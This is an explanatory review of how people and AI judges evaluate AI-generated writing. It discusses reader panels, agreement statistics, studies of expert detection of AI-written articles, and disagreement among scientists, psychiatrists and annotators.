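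| Fine-tuned | Style | Trained | 74% | 8.16 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 80% | 16.65 | 0.26 |

Trained readers clearly preferred the quality of the human writing to that of prompted AI, while general readers leaned towards the AI. When the AI was fine-tuned, both groups chose its writing more often, for both quality and style.

The trained readers' 58% is less certain than its reported confidence interval of 52% to 64% suggests. That interval accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for three readers judging the same pair. Those three usually agreed, so the 270 judgements contain less information than 270 independent ones would. Accounting for shared pairs instead gives a range of roughly 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. The preference on style is large enough that its range still excludes an even split after the same adjustment.

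GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned AI's excerpts, and the researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the summary. The human excerpts don't seem to have been corrected in the same way, since one of those in the paper still contains the typo "fanatasizing".

### How readers who disagree can share a preference

General readers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict when they judged the quality of text from prompted AI (kappa = 0.08). Their choices were not purely random, however, since they chose the AI text in 57% of 2,850 judgements, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

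Both results can be true because of how kappa corrects for chance. Suppose that every general reader has a 70% chance of choosing the AI excerpt in every pair. Two readers will both choose the AI in 49% of pairs and both choose the human writer in 9%, so they will agree 58% of the time. Chance agreement also comes to 58%:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Kappa is therefore 0, even though readers prefer the AI text in 70% of judgements. The formula counts their shared preference for AI text as chance agreement, so kappa rises above 0 only if readers agree more often than chance about which pairs are exceptions to that preference.

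The same correction makes kappas hard to compare between groups. Two general readers judging the style of fine-tuned AI text agreed about as often as two trained readers judging the quality of prompted AI text (77% of the time), but kappa was 0.26 for the general readers and 0.41 for the trained readers.

Kappa also describes individual readers, not the average of a panel. If we treat it as the correlation between two readers' choices, a standard formula predicts how closely the averages of two separate panels would match:

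panel reliability = number of readers × kappa / (1 + (number of readers − 1) × kappa)

The reliability of a panel's combined judgement is 0.62 for 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08, and 0.68 for three trained readers with a kappa of 0.41. One general reader's choice is almost no help in predicting how other general readers would judge the same pair, but the combined judgement of 19 is about as repeatable as that of three trained readers. The two panels would tend to reach different results, though, because one group leans towards AI writing and the other towards human writing.

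### Carelessness, taste or different criteria

Random clicking can't explain why the groups differed, because it only moves a result towards 50%. The prompted AI won 57% of the general readers' quality judgements. If these readers had shared the trained readers' taste and some had clicked at random, the AI would still have won less than half.

General readers also responded to the text itself. They chose GPT-4o's prompted excerpts 62% of the time for quality but Gemini's only 50% of the time. When they could compare the excerpts with the author's own passage, they picked out the fine-tuned imitations at least as readily as the trained readers did. Some may still have clicked carelessly, which would help explain the low kappa.

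The possibility that readers took a shortcut is harder to rule out. Someone who skims may choose whichever excerpt is easier to read, and AI prose tends to be smooth. That would produce a consistent preference for AI text, just as choosing the longer answer produced a consistent preference in the chatbot comparisons.

Varied taste explains the low kappa better than it explains the general readers' lean towards AI writing. If half of them liked plain prose and half liked ornate prose, they would often disagree, but their choices between AI and human writing could easily balance out. Since the choices did not balance out, the readers must also have had something in common that favoured AI.

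The reasons readers gave may partly explain why the two groups preferred different texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons given by the 28 trained writers and an earlier sample of 131 general readers. The general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The trained writers gave longer reasons (126 words on average, compared with 79) and pointed to particular lines, the narrator's voice and what the imagery contributed.

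The trained readers often noticed the same faults independently. In a GPT-4o imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, two of the three readers objected to a comparison between the passing weeks and an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two also objected to email subject lines that were "like tarot cards".

A general reader found a fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte hard to grasp and had to reread it, then chose the plainer human version. A trained reader preferred the imitation because its voice was more distinctive. Both readers noticed much the same quality in the prose but valued it differently. The general reader's rereading shows that they weren't careless.

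The wording of the question may have widened the gap. The researchers told readers to consider coherence ("how well ideas flow together"), fluency ("natural and smooth writing") and effectiveness, so general readers who rewarded flow were following the instructions. The trained readers seem to have also applied criteria they had learned in years of writing workshops. General readers might have chosen differently if they had been asked about originality or voice.

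Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for features that put trained readers off. Claude listed possible clichés in every excerpt, and the researchers kept only those that two researchers had independently accepted. Cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belonged to a cliché, accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high score from Pangram, an AI detector, and rejection by trained readers. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not statistically significant.

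Clichés therefore explain a fairly small part of the link. Even with two other measures of style added, about three quarters of it remained unexplained. The link adds little to the main result, because Pangram scored nearly all the prompted AI excerpts very high and nearly all the human ones near zero. Finding that trained readers rejected high-scoring texts is therefore almost the same as finding that they preferred human writing.

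### Screening readers by their reasons

Every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences that referred to the texts, and the researchers also used these reasons as a quality check. They flagged readers for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off topic or inconsistent with their choice. They excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or whose reasons Pangram identified as AI-written.

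A stated reason that contradicts the reader's choice is good evidence of a problem. A reason that refers to a specific line shows that the reader, or a chatbot they used, read at least that line. A generic reason is weaker evidence of a problem, because someone may sincerely prefer an excerpt because it is "beautiful" and be unable to say more. Strict screening would remove such people and leave a group that was better at explaining its taste, and so more like the trained readers.

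The 30-second time limit was very lenient, since reading two 450-word excerpts that quickly means reading 1,800 words a minute, with no time left to write. Someone who skimmed both excerpts for a minute and wrote a plausible sentence about each would have passed.

The researchers don't report how many people these rules excluded, so readers can't tell whether the 516 were nearly everyone who took part or the most careful members of a much larger group. Readers also can't check whether the preference for AI was stronger or weaker among the people who failed. If it was much stronger, the preference among those who remained might partly reflect skimming that the checks missed.

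Adding readers changed one conclusion. With 131 general readers and choices counted by majority vote, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between general readers and trained writers once the AI was fine-tuned. With 516 general readers and every choice counted individually, the difference was significant on both quality and style. The groups had moved closer together, but general readers still favoured the AI more than trained writers did.

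### Two kinds of reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to sort 101 readers by the features of the texts each preferred. The readers had rated 1,471 stories and film synopses for five earlier studies.

They started from the idea that a reader gives each feature of a text a weight, and that the text's appeal is the weighted sum:

appeal = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + ...

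Suppose story A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for rhetorical variety, while story B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A reader who weights readability at 0.7 and variety at 0.3 prefers A, by 0.75 to 0.62. A reader with the opposite weights prefers B, by 0.78 to 0.55. Both have read carefully and perceived the same qualities, but they disagree about which story is better.

The researchers measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two texts that person had rated higher. The method can handle more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, and the researchers recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. A second program then sorted the readers into two groups without information about their backgrounds.

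The choices of one group, mainly ordinary readers, depended more on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, while those of the other, mainly critics and professional writers, depended more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the two groups.

This fits the reasons that readers gave in the imitation study. But the five earlier studies used different texts as well as different readers, as four of them show:

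| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small language model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Readers with more expertise were also comparing AI with better human writers. Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories if they had read them. The same problem affects the two groups of readers, because a feature can predict someone's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read. If every story in a set is equally readable, readability will seem not to matter to anyone who rated that set. The program may therefore have grouped readers partly by the study they took part in instead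 of by their taste.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs, so their study is better evidence that trained and general readers differ. Marco and colleagues offer a more detailed account of how the two groups differ, but researchers would need to test it by changing one feature of a text at a time and showing every version to both kinds of reader.

### Whose preference to measure

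General readers' preferences deserve considerable weight because these readers far outnumber trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers are also closer to the people who buy books. This matters in copyright disputes, where American courts ask whether AI text could replace the original books in the market. The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

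The trained readers' higher agreement doesn't prove that they judge better. They had learned to value similar things in similar programmes. One of them told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's "homogenizing voice" was no different from the homogenising effect of American creative-writing degrees. The same 28 people also wrote all the human excerpts. Although nobody judged their own work, they may have favoured prose by people with the same training.

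The argument for using trained readers is that they notice things that matter beyond a first impression. A stock phrase can seem vivid to someone who has rarely seen it but tiresome to someone who reads for a living. General readers might also tire of it after 300 pages, but a test with short excerpts can't show this. Even trained readers sometimes choose the easiest text. After learning that AI had written some of the excerpts they preferred, one admitted that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and had perhaps passed over something newer.

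Blind choices are also an imperfect guide to what general readers would buy. Book buyers usually know who the author is, and many may care whether the author is a person. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI text if they knew its source, or how much a lower price would matter.

A reward model trained on the general readers' quality judgements would learn to favour the prompted AI excerpts, including their clichés, while one that used the trained readers' judgements would learn to score those excerpts lower. Marco and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences reduced a measure of originality by about 30%. That doesn't prove that the raters' taste caused the drop, but a company that wants original prose has reason to consider who its raters are.

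Experts can be more accurate than crowd workers when a question has a right answer, such as whether a summary matches its source. In the imitation study, trained readers strongly preferred the writing quality of the human excerpts to that of the prompted AI excerpts, while general readers leaned towards the AI versions. The trained readers' judgements would therefore have been a poor guide to the public's preference, and an editor looking for tired imagery would have learned little from the general readers' votes. Experts and the crowd may be answering different questions when they judge literary quality, so researchers need to decide whose preference they want to measure before they recruit anyone.

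## Detecting AI-written articles: what five experienced readers achieved

The question of whether a person or a model wrote a text has a right answer, unlike that of which story is better. Researchers can therefore measure how often each reader is right and choose judges by accuracy rather than by profession.

Crowd workers did badly in an early test. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed Mechanical Turk workers short stories, news articles and recipes. The 390 workers asked to tell human texts from those written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, were right 49.9% of the time. Carelessness alone probably doesn't account for this, because the researchers had already rejected people whose explanations were vague, copied or inconsistent with their answers. Many workers judged by spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well.

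The researchers then gave new workers one of three kinds of short training. Some read advice about which features to look for and reached 52% accuracy. Others practised on three texts, saw the answers with explanations, and reached 55%. A third group compared each practice text with a counterpart from the other source, human or AI, and reached 53%. Only the second kind of training improved accuracy significantly overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

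### Finding five good readers

A group's accuracy can average near 50% even if a few members are very good at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked for such people in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Karpinska and Iyyer had earlier compared Mechanical Turk workers with English teachers, but this time they avoided Mechanical Turk and hired freelancers through Upwork.

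The freelancers read articles in batches of 60. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles, which the readers didn't see. For each article, readers chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. The basic pay was $2 an article.

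Of the first five people hired, four did little better than chance. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got 58 of 60 right. The other four received the same pay and also had to explain every answer, so a lack of effort probably wasn't the problem. They were also confident in their answers, with an average confidence rating of 4.03.

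Three of the four unsuccessful readers did some writing or editing for a living but had rarely or never used a chatbot. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used chatbots daily, though not for writing. The researchers therefore recruited ten more freelancers who worked in editing or writing, often used language models and had edited the models' output.

These ten took two tests:

1. They judged five articles that had fooled at least three of the original five readers. Five people got four or more right.
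2. Those five judged the rest of the first batch, and four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60.

The four joined the successful reader from the first group. The paper's title suggests that people who often use ChatGPT for writing typically have this skill, but six of the ten recruits were such people and did not qualify. Some of the six may have been good readers, since someone with an 80% chance of judging each of the five difficult articles correctly would still fail the first test about a quarter of the time. The longer test matters because someone guessing would pass the first one 19% of the time. Even a reader with a true accuracy of 80% would get 54 or more out of 60 on the longer test only about 3% of the time.

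### Five batches of articles

The five experts then judged four more batches without learning which answers were right. The table gives the number of articles, out of 60, that each expert classified correctly.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Expert 2 | 59 | 45 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 88.0% |
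| Expert 3 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 35 | 29 | 78.7% |
| Expert 4 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 95.7% |
| Expert 5 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 96.0% |
| Majority vote | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 60 | 99.7% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was AI-written but judged human. Results from the first batch overstate the experts' ability, because they had to do well on it to be chosen. On the other 240 articles, they individually averaged 89.7%, and the majority vote still made only one mistake.

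For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence, a common way to evade automatic detectors. This seems to have added words that the model overuses. When the experts correctly identified a paraphrased article, they mentioned such words in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles.

For the humanised batch, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues, combined the lists into a guide and told o1-Pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. The experts became less confident, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles, but the majority still classified every article correctly. Among automatic detectors, Binoculars caught 6.7% of these AI articles, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 46.7%, and Pangram caught 90% to 97%, depending on the version. The researchers didn't test text from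 models fine-tuned on one author's books, which automatic detectors often miss.

### What gave the articles away

The experts mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. They knew which words and phrases models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the unsuccessful readers suspected any fancy word. The unsuccessful readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more small errors.

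The experts differed in what they looked for. Only Expert 1 noticed that the models often gave invented people the same few names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Expert 4 considered how an article flowed and why someone would have written it, and Expert 5 asked whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

The experts' clues sometimes misled them. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because a journalist had used a word like "delve". Expert 3 didn't mention formality when judging the Claude and paraphrased batches. But o1-Pro's articles were more informal, and Expert 3 took their contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Expert 3 caught only five of the 30 o1-Pro articles and none of the 30 humanised ones.

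### Why five can be enough

Suppose that each of five readers has a probability *p* of being right about an article, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all five are, or exactly four, or exactly three:

probability that the majority is right = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If each of the five readers is independently right 90% of the time, the chances that all five, exactly four or exactly three are right are 59.0%, 32.8% and 7.3%, so the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, like the crowd workers who had practised on three texts, the majority is right only 59% of the time.

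Adding readers makes a majority vote more accurate, but slowly. If each reader is right 55% of the time, the vote needs about 540 readers to be right 99% of the time. Adding readers who are right exactly half the time doesn't help at all. Clark and colleagues paid $0.35 per text judged to the workers who practised, so 540 votes would cost about $190 per text. Russell and colleagues paid each expert an average of $2.82 per article including bonuses, or about $14 for all five, and their articles were much longer.

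### When readers make the same mistake

The calculation fails if readers tend to be wrong about the same articles. Suppose that 5% of AI articles are so convincing that everyone takes them for human, and that each reader correctly identifies 94.7% of the rest. Each reader is still right 90% of the time, but the majority of five is right only 94.9% of the time, and adding more readers cannot raise that above 95%.

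A large crowd's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. If workers are right 80% of the time on half the texts and 30% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is 55%. A majority vote of several hundred workers will get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy will be 50%.

Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, asked 68 translators to rate three Italian short stories from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). Two were by ChatGPT-4o and one was by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Eleven translators clearly separated Moravia's story from the others and labelled all three correctly. Nine separated it just as clearly but thought it was the artificial one. The average rating was 4.78 for Moravia's story and 4.22 for one of the ChatGPT stories, so a panel that averaged its scores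 would have judged Moravia's the more machine-like of the two.

Years of translation experience did not predict success. By Farrell's estimate of the odds, guessing alone would have produced five or six fully correct answers, so several of the eleven may have been lucky. Three stories are too few to identify which translators have the skill.

The five experts' errors seem to have been close to independent. If each expert had erred independently, at the rate seen in each batch, the majority would have been wrong about 1.3 times in 300, and it was wrong once. One error is too few to rule out some overlap, but the variety of clues the experts used makes independence plausible. Expert 3's failure on the humanised articles didn't change the majority verdict because at least three of the other four always got them right. If all five had treated slang as proof of a human writer, the majority would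 have got every one of those articles wrong.

The majority missed only one article. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few clues of those kinds in it, and they outvoted the other two. Experts who look for similar clues can make the same mistakes, so researchers choosing a panel have reason to check what its members look for as well as how often they are right.

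### Does the skill last?

All the models in the experiment are now out of date. Testing the same five people, or others who had passed a similar test, on newly written articles would show directly whether such readers can still detect AI-written text, but the evidence from 2026 is less direct.

Readers who weren't chosen for their accuracy still do poorly. In Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), *TURING*, 214 people judged texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time. Practice during the task made almost no difference. Visitors to Lancaster University's *Original editions* (2026) averaged 64.8% on hotel reviews. For news, the participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) couldn't tell human writing from the output of any of six models, some of them small. A review of earlier research, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), lists similar failures among surgeons, therapists and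 university instructors, though often with fewer than ten judges. Each group could have included a few excellent readers despite its low average. The average for Russell and colleagues' first five readers, for example, wouldn't have shown that one of them got 58 right.

Results were more encouraging in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), where 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy in detecting AI-generated text across nine languages. This supports the idea that some people are good at detecting AI-generated text in writing other than American journalism. But the researchers first released the work in February 2025, so it doesn't show how well people detect text from 2026 models.

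Newer models were harder to detect in a study of literary translation. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 avid readers long excerpts from recent novels, each in a published translation and in one produced with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After reading both versions, the readers identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons. Eight of their 20 most confident guesses were wrong.

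This doesn't show that Russell and colleagues' experts would fail on current articles. A translation takes its plot, characters and dialogue from a human author, which leaves fewer places for a model's habits to show. The readers also qualified by how much they read, not by a detection test. The researchers asked the readers about their use of AI, but 15 people making two comparisons each are far too few to establish whether heavier users are better at detection.

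Clues can quickly become unreliable. Russell and colleagues' experts thought that models avoided dashes, so a dash suggested a human writer. A year or so later, one of the novel readers called em-dashes "a classic sign of AI", and that belief led at least one person to pick the human translation as the machine's. Readers who did well before can also misjudge a new model's text, as Expert 3 did with o1-Pro's informal style. Readers who passed a test on older models therefore need to be tested again on newer ones.

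Current AI writing still contains signs that give it away. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge who had written each document in a large collection. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Accuracy remained high on stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the result. The models also gave reasons that matched traits researchers had already found in AI writing. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a practised reader can see the same signs.

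The practical case for hiring people to detect AI-written text has weakened. In early 2025, Russell and colleagues could argue that people explained their decisions while most detectors gave only a label or a score. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol now gives explanations too, and checks 1,000 documents for $27, compared with about $14,000 for five experts.

### Accuracy at detection and judgement of quality

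The experiment is still useful for showing how to choose judges. A test of 60 articles separated good readers from bad ones, at least for articles like those in the test. Readers' confidence didn't separate them, and in Farrell's study neither did professional experience.

Such a test requires known correct answers. If researchers can establish these independently, they can use the same method to find people who notice factual errors or unsupported claims. But they can't assume that someone who recognises AI prose is also a good judge of its quality.

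Asking the same person to do both may even distort the result. In 28 of the 30 comparisons of translated novels, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one, although they identified the AI version only slightly more often than chance. Either they assumed the better translation must be human, or their belief about who had translated it affected how much they liked it. Ferstler and colleagues asked readers for their preference before their final guess, but had already asked them to guess after each version, so the order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right.

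## When experts disagree too: unclear criteria and small panels

Researchers can check whether a person has correctly identified AI text when they know who wrote each article. Nobody has a correct answer for whether a criticism of a physics paper is important, or whether a chatbot showed a distressed user enough empathy, so researchers usually hire experts and check whether the experts agree.

### Scientists judging peer reviews

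Kim and colleagues had their 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and agents running on three AI models from late 2025 wrote the rest. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The scientists worked in the relevant subfields and spent about three hours on each paper, but had no training or calibration session.

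For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same 908 criticisms.

| Question | Criticisms | Same answer | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The kappas for correctness and significance are almost equal, but for different reasons. For correctness, the ratings were lopsided, as in the second kappa example. The figures imply that both scientists called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and that they disagreed on 129. Of the 165 that at least one scientist called incorrect, both called only 22% incorrect. The ratings for evidence were even more lopsided.

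The scientists really did disagree about significance. They used the three categories more evenly, so chance agreement was only about 42%, and they gave different answers for 298 of the 743 criticisms, all of which they had already agreed were correct. Scientists also disagree about whole papers. Kim and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which a major AI conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

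Kim and colleagues prefer AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the formula is:

chance agreement = 2 × share in one category × share in the other

About 89% of the correctness ratings were "correct", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.20 under AC1's formula and 0.80 under kappa's. AC1 looks "almost perfect" at 0.82 because its chance estimate is so low. But two people who each called 89% of the criticisms correct at random, without reading them, would still have an AC1 of about 0.75.

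The scientists agreed more often when rejecting AI criticisms than when rejecting human ones. Of the 67 AI criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected 25, compared with 11 of 98 human criticisms. The format may have helped, since the AI reviews stated each claim separately from its evidence, while the human criticisms were ordinary paragraphs. Scientists also had to judge whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", and to answer no if they had even slight doubt. One scientist could therefore reject a valid but vague criticism that another accepted. Asking about correctness and clarity separately would show how often this happened.

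In the main result, scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Disagreement about individual criticisms doesn't undermine this comparison much, because the same scientist judged both the AI and human reviews of a paper, so differences in strictness largely cancel out. The study's design is a bigger concern. The AI reviewers could list only their five most important points, which should raise the average significance of their criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, and any bias they shared would not lower their agreement.

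### Psychiatrists grading chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, held a 90-minute calibration session in which three psychiatrists reviewed the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. The psychiatrists then independently scored 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, without knowing which model had written each answer. They used eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

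Agreement was still poor, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

The lowest value was for how well an answer made the chatbot's limitations clear. Psychiatrist A gave an average of 3.8 on this scale and psychiatrist C gave 2.1. The researchers point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, so A's score made little difference to C's.

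Interviews revealed why the experts disagreed. C gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Part of this disagreement is a problem with the question, although Jafari and colleagues call it an irreducible conflict of values. All three experts would probably agree on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI. They might still disagree about whether it should, but the people who commission the evaluation can decide that and put it in the instructions.

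The paper also describes a 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another.

The researchers emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed more about safety-critical answers. Scores for answers about suicidal thoughts differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

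Other clinicians have agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Experts can therefore agree about suicide risk, although the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different scales and coefficients.

Experts' agreement can depend as much on what they are asked to judge as on their field. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians had an average kappa of 0.61 when marking models' answers correct or incorrect, but an alpha of only 0.21 when rating how difficult the questions were. Counting only exact agreement can also make small differences look serious. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians gave a medical chatbot identical scores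 on a six-point scale only 48.7% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other 88.8% of the time.

### Judges who answer different questions

People can read carefully and still misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Ehud Reiter, in *Human eval*, collects examples from researchers who repeated earlier evaluations of generated text. In one, a system defined the geological term "etchplain" as "see etchplain". The definition is useless, but the judges had to say whether it was fluent, and they disagreed. They had seen a few examples of fluency, but none like this.

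In another evaluation, judges counted redundancies. One text said that a pub delivered takeaways "in the low price range", then repeated that the pub was in the low price range. The instructions didn't make clear whether this was one redundancy, two or three, a problem that an attention check would not have caught. The new judges' counts were very different from the original ones.

Better definitions don't always help. Reiter describes a team that improved the definition of fluency with little effect. Reiter recommends that researchers work with experts to agree on what they are measuring before the evaluation starts. If they have to use crowd workers, they should run a pilot to find out how people understand the task.

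A judge may also lack information about the text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant context. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty.

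Uncertainty from missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying that context would still leave most of the disagreement. Unusual physicians weren't the main cause either, since removing the votes of the seven most extreme ones reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Hard texts and unreliable readers

Researchers can separate ambiguous texts from inattentive readers by giving different groups the same texts and rules. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 14 tasks from published political science studies. Each task was to answer a yes-or-no question about 100 human-written texts, such as whether a speech treated climate change as a security threat. The three researchers, who were all doctoral students, judged every text, as did 13 language models. The students worked independently and didn't discuss hard cases.

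They also recruited 165 crowd workers who had passed attention checks. Each judged 20 texts from one task: the ten the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

The students' agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The texts they disputed on emotive rhetoric included parliamentary courtesies, such as thanking a colleague for an effective campaign, and careful readers can easily disagree about whether such routine praise is emotive.

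All the groups tended to disagree on the same texts. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed best, the models matched a student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% when they didn't. Crowd workers also disagreed more about texts that had divided the students. Inattention alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since someone who isn't reading will make mistakes on easy texts as well as hard ones.

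The researchers also recruited specialists with doctorates for two of the tasks. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The way the researchers chose the texts partly explains the models' figures, but not the specialists' or students'. The specialists and students agreed much less on the hard texts than on the easy ones, which suggests that the hard texts were ambiguous under the rules. The crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time even on the easy texts, so ambiguity can't be their main problem. They may have been inattentive despite passing the attention checks, or read carefully without understanding an unfamiliar academic concept.

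Crowd workers also agreed with the students less than the models did. Across all 14 tasks, their average alpha with the students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models were closer to the students in 11 of the tasks.

The researchers then rewrote the rules for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this gain may not have come from the wording, because the students had written the new rules themselves and had already judged the same texts.

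The crowd workers provide a fairer test, since the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new rules. The clearer new rules made the workers more consistent with one another, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the students also rose, from 60% to 66%, but with only 22 workers, that increase could easily be chance.

### Replacing people with LLM judges

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models apply written rules about as consistently as attentive people do, so when a model and a person label a text differently, the model isn't necessarily wrong. They suggest having several models label the texts and asking people to review the ones the models disagree on.

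The comparison sets a fairly low bar, because the students had no training or practice. GPT-5.5 also helped write the rules and was one of the models tested. The researchers partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis with detailed rules from three other projects, where the best models still matched people about as well as people matched one another. But these were classification tasks, so the results may not apply to judgements of writing quality.

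The hotel summaries in *Real-World Summarization* are a counterexample. GPT-4o marked errors almost everywhere and o3-mini marked almost none, so asking people to review every highlight on which the two models disagreed would have meant reviewing nearly all of them. The models differed in how readily they reported errors, which made their disagreement a poor sign of ambiguity. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. When the models were told to be more lenient and shown a correct highlight, they marked more errors.

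Gemma3 came closest to the human mix of labels, but it rarely marked claims as non-checkable. The researchers considered non-checkable claims one of the two error types most likely to harm the business. All three models are now old, but their failures are a reason to test any new judge on the task it will do.

Disagreement among experts also limits what such a test can show. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that explain care after a hospital stay, physicians agreed that most conversations were good but couldn't reliably rank them. Three LLM judges of different strengths correlated almost equally with the physicians' scores, between 0.28 and 0.29. A stronger judge can't match experts' rankings more closely when the experts don't share a stable ranking.

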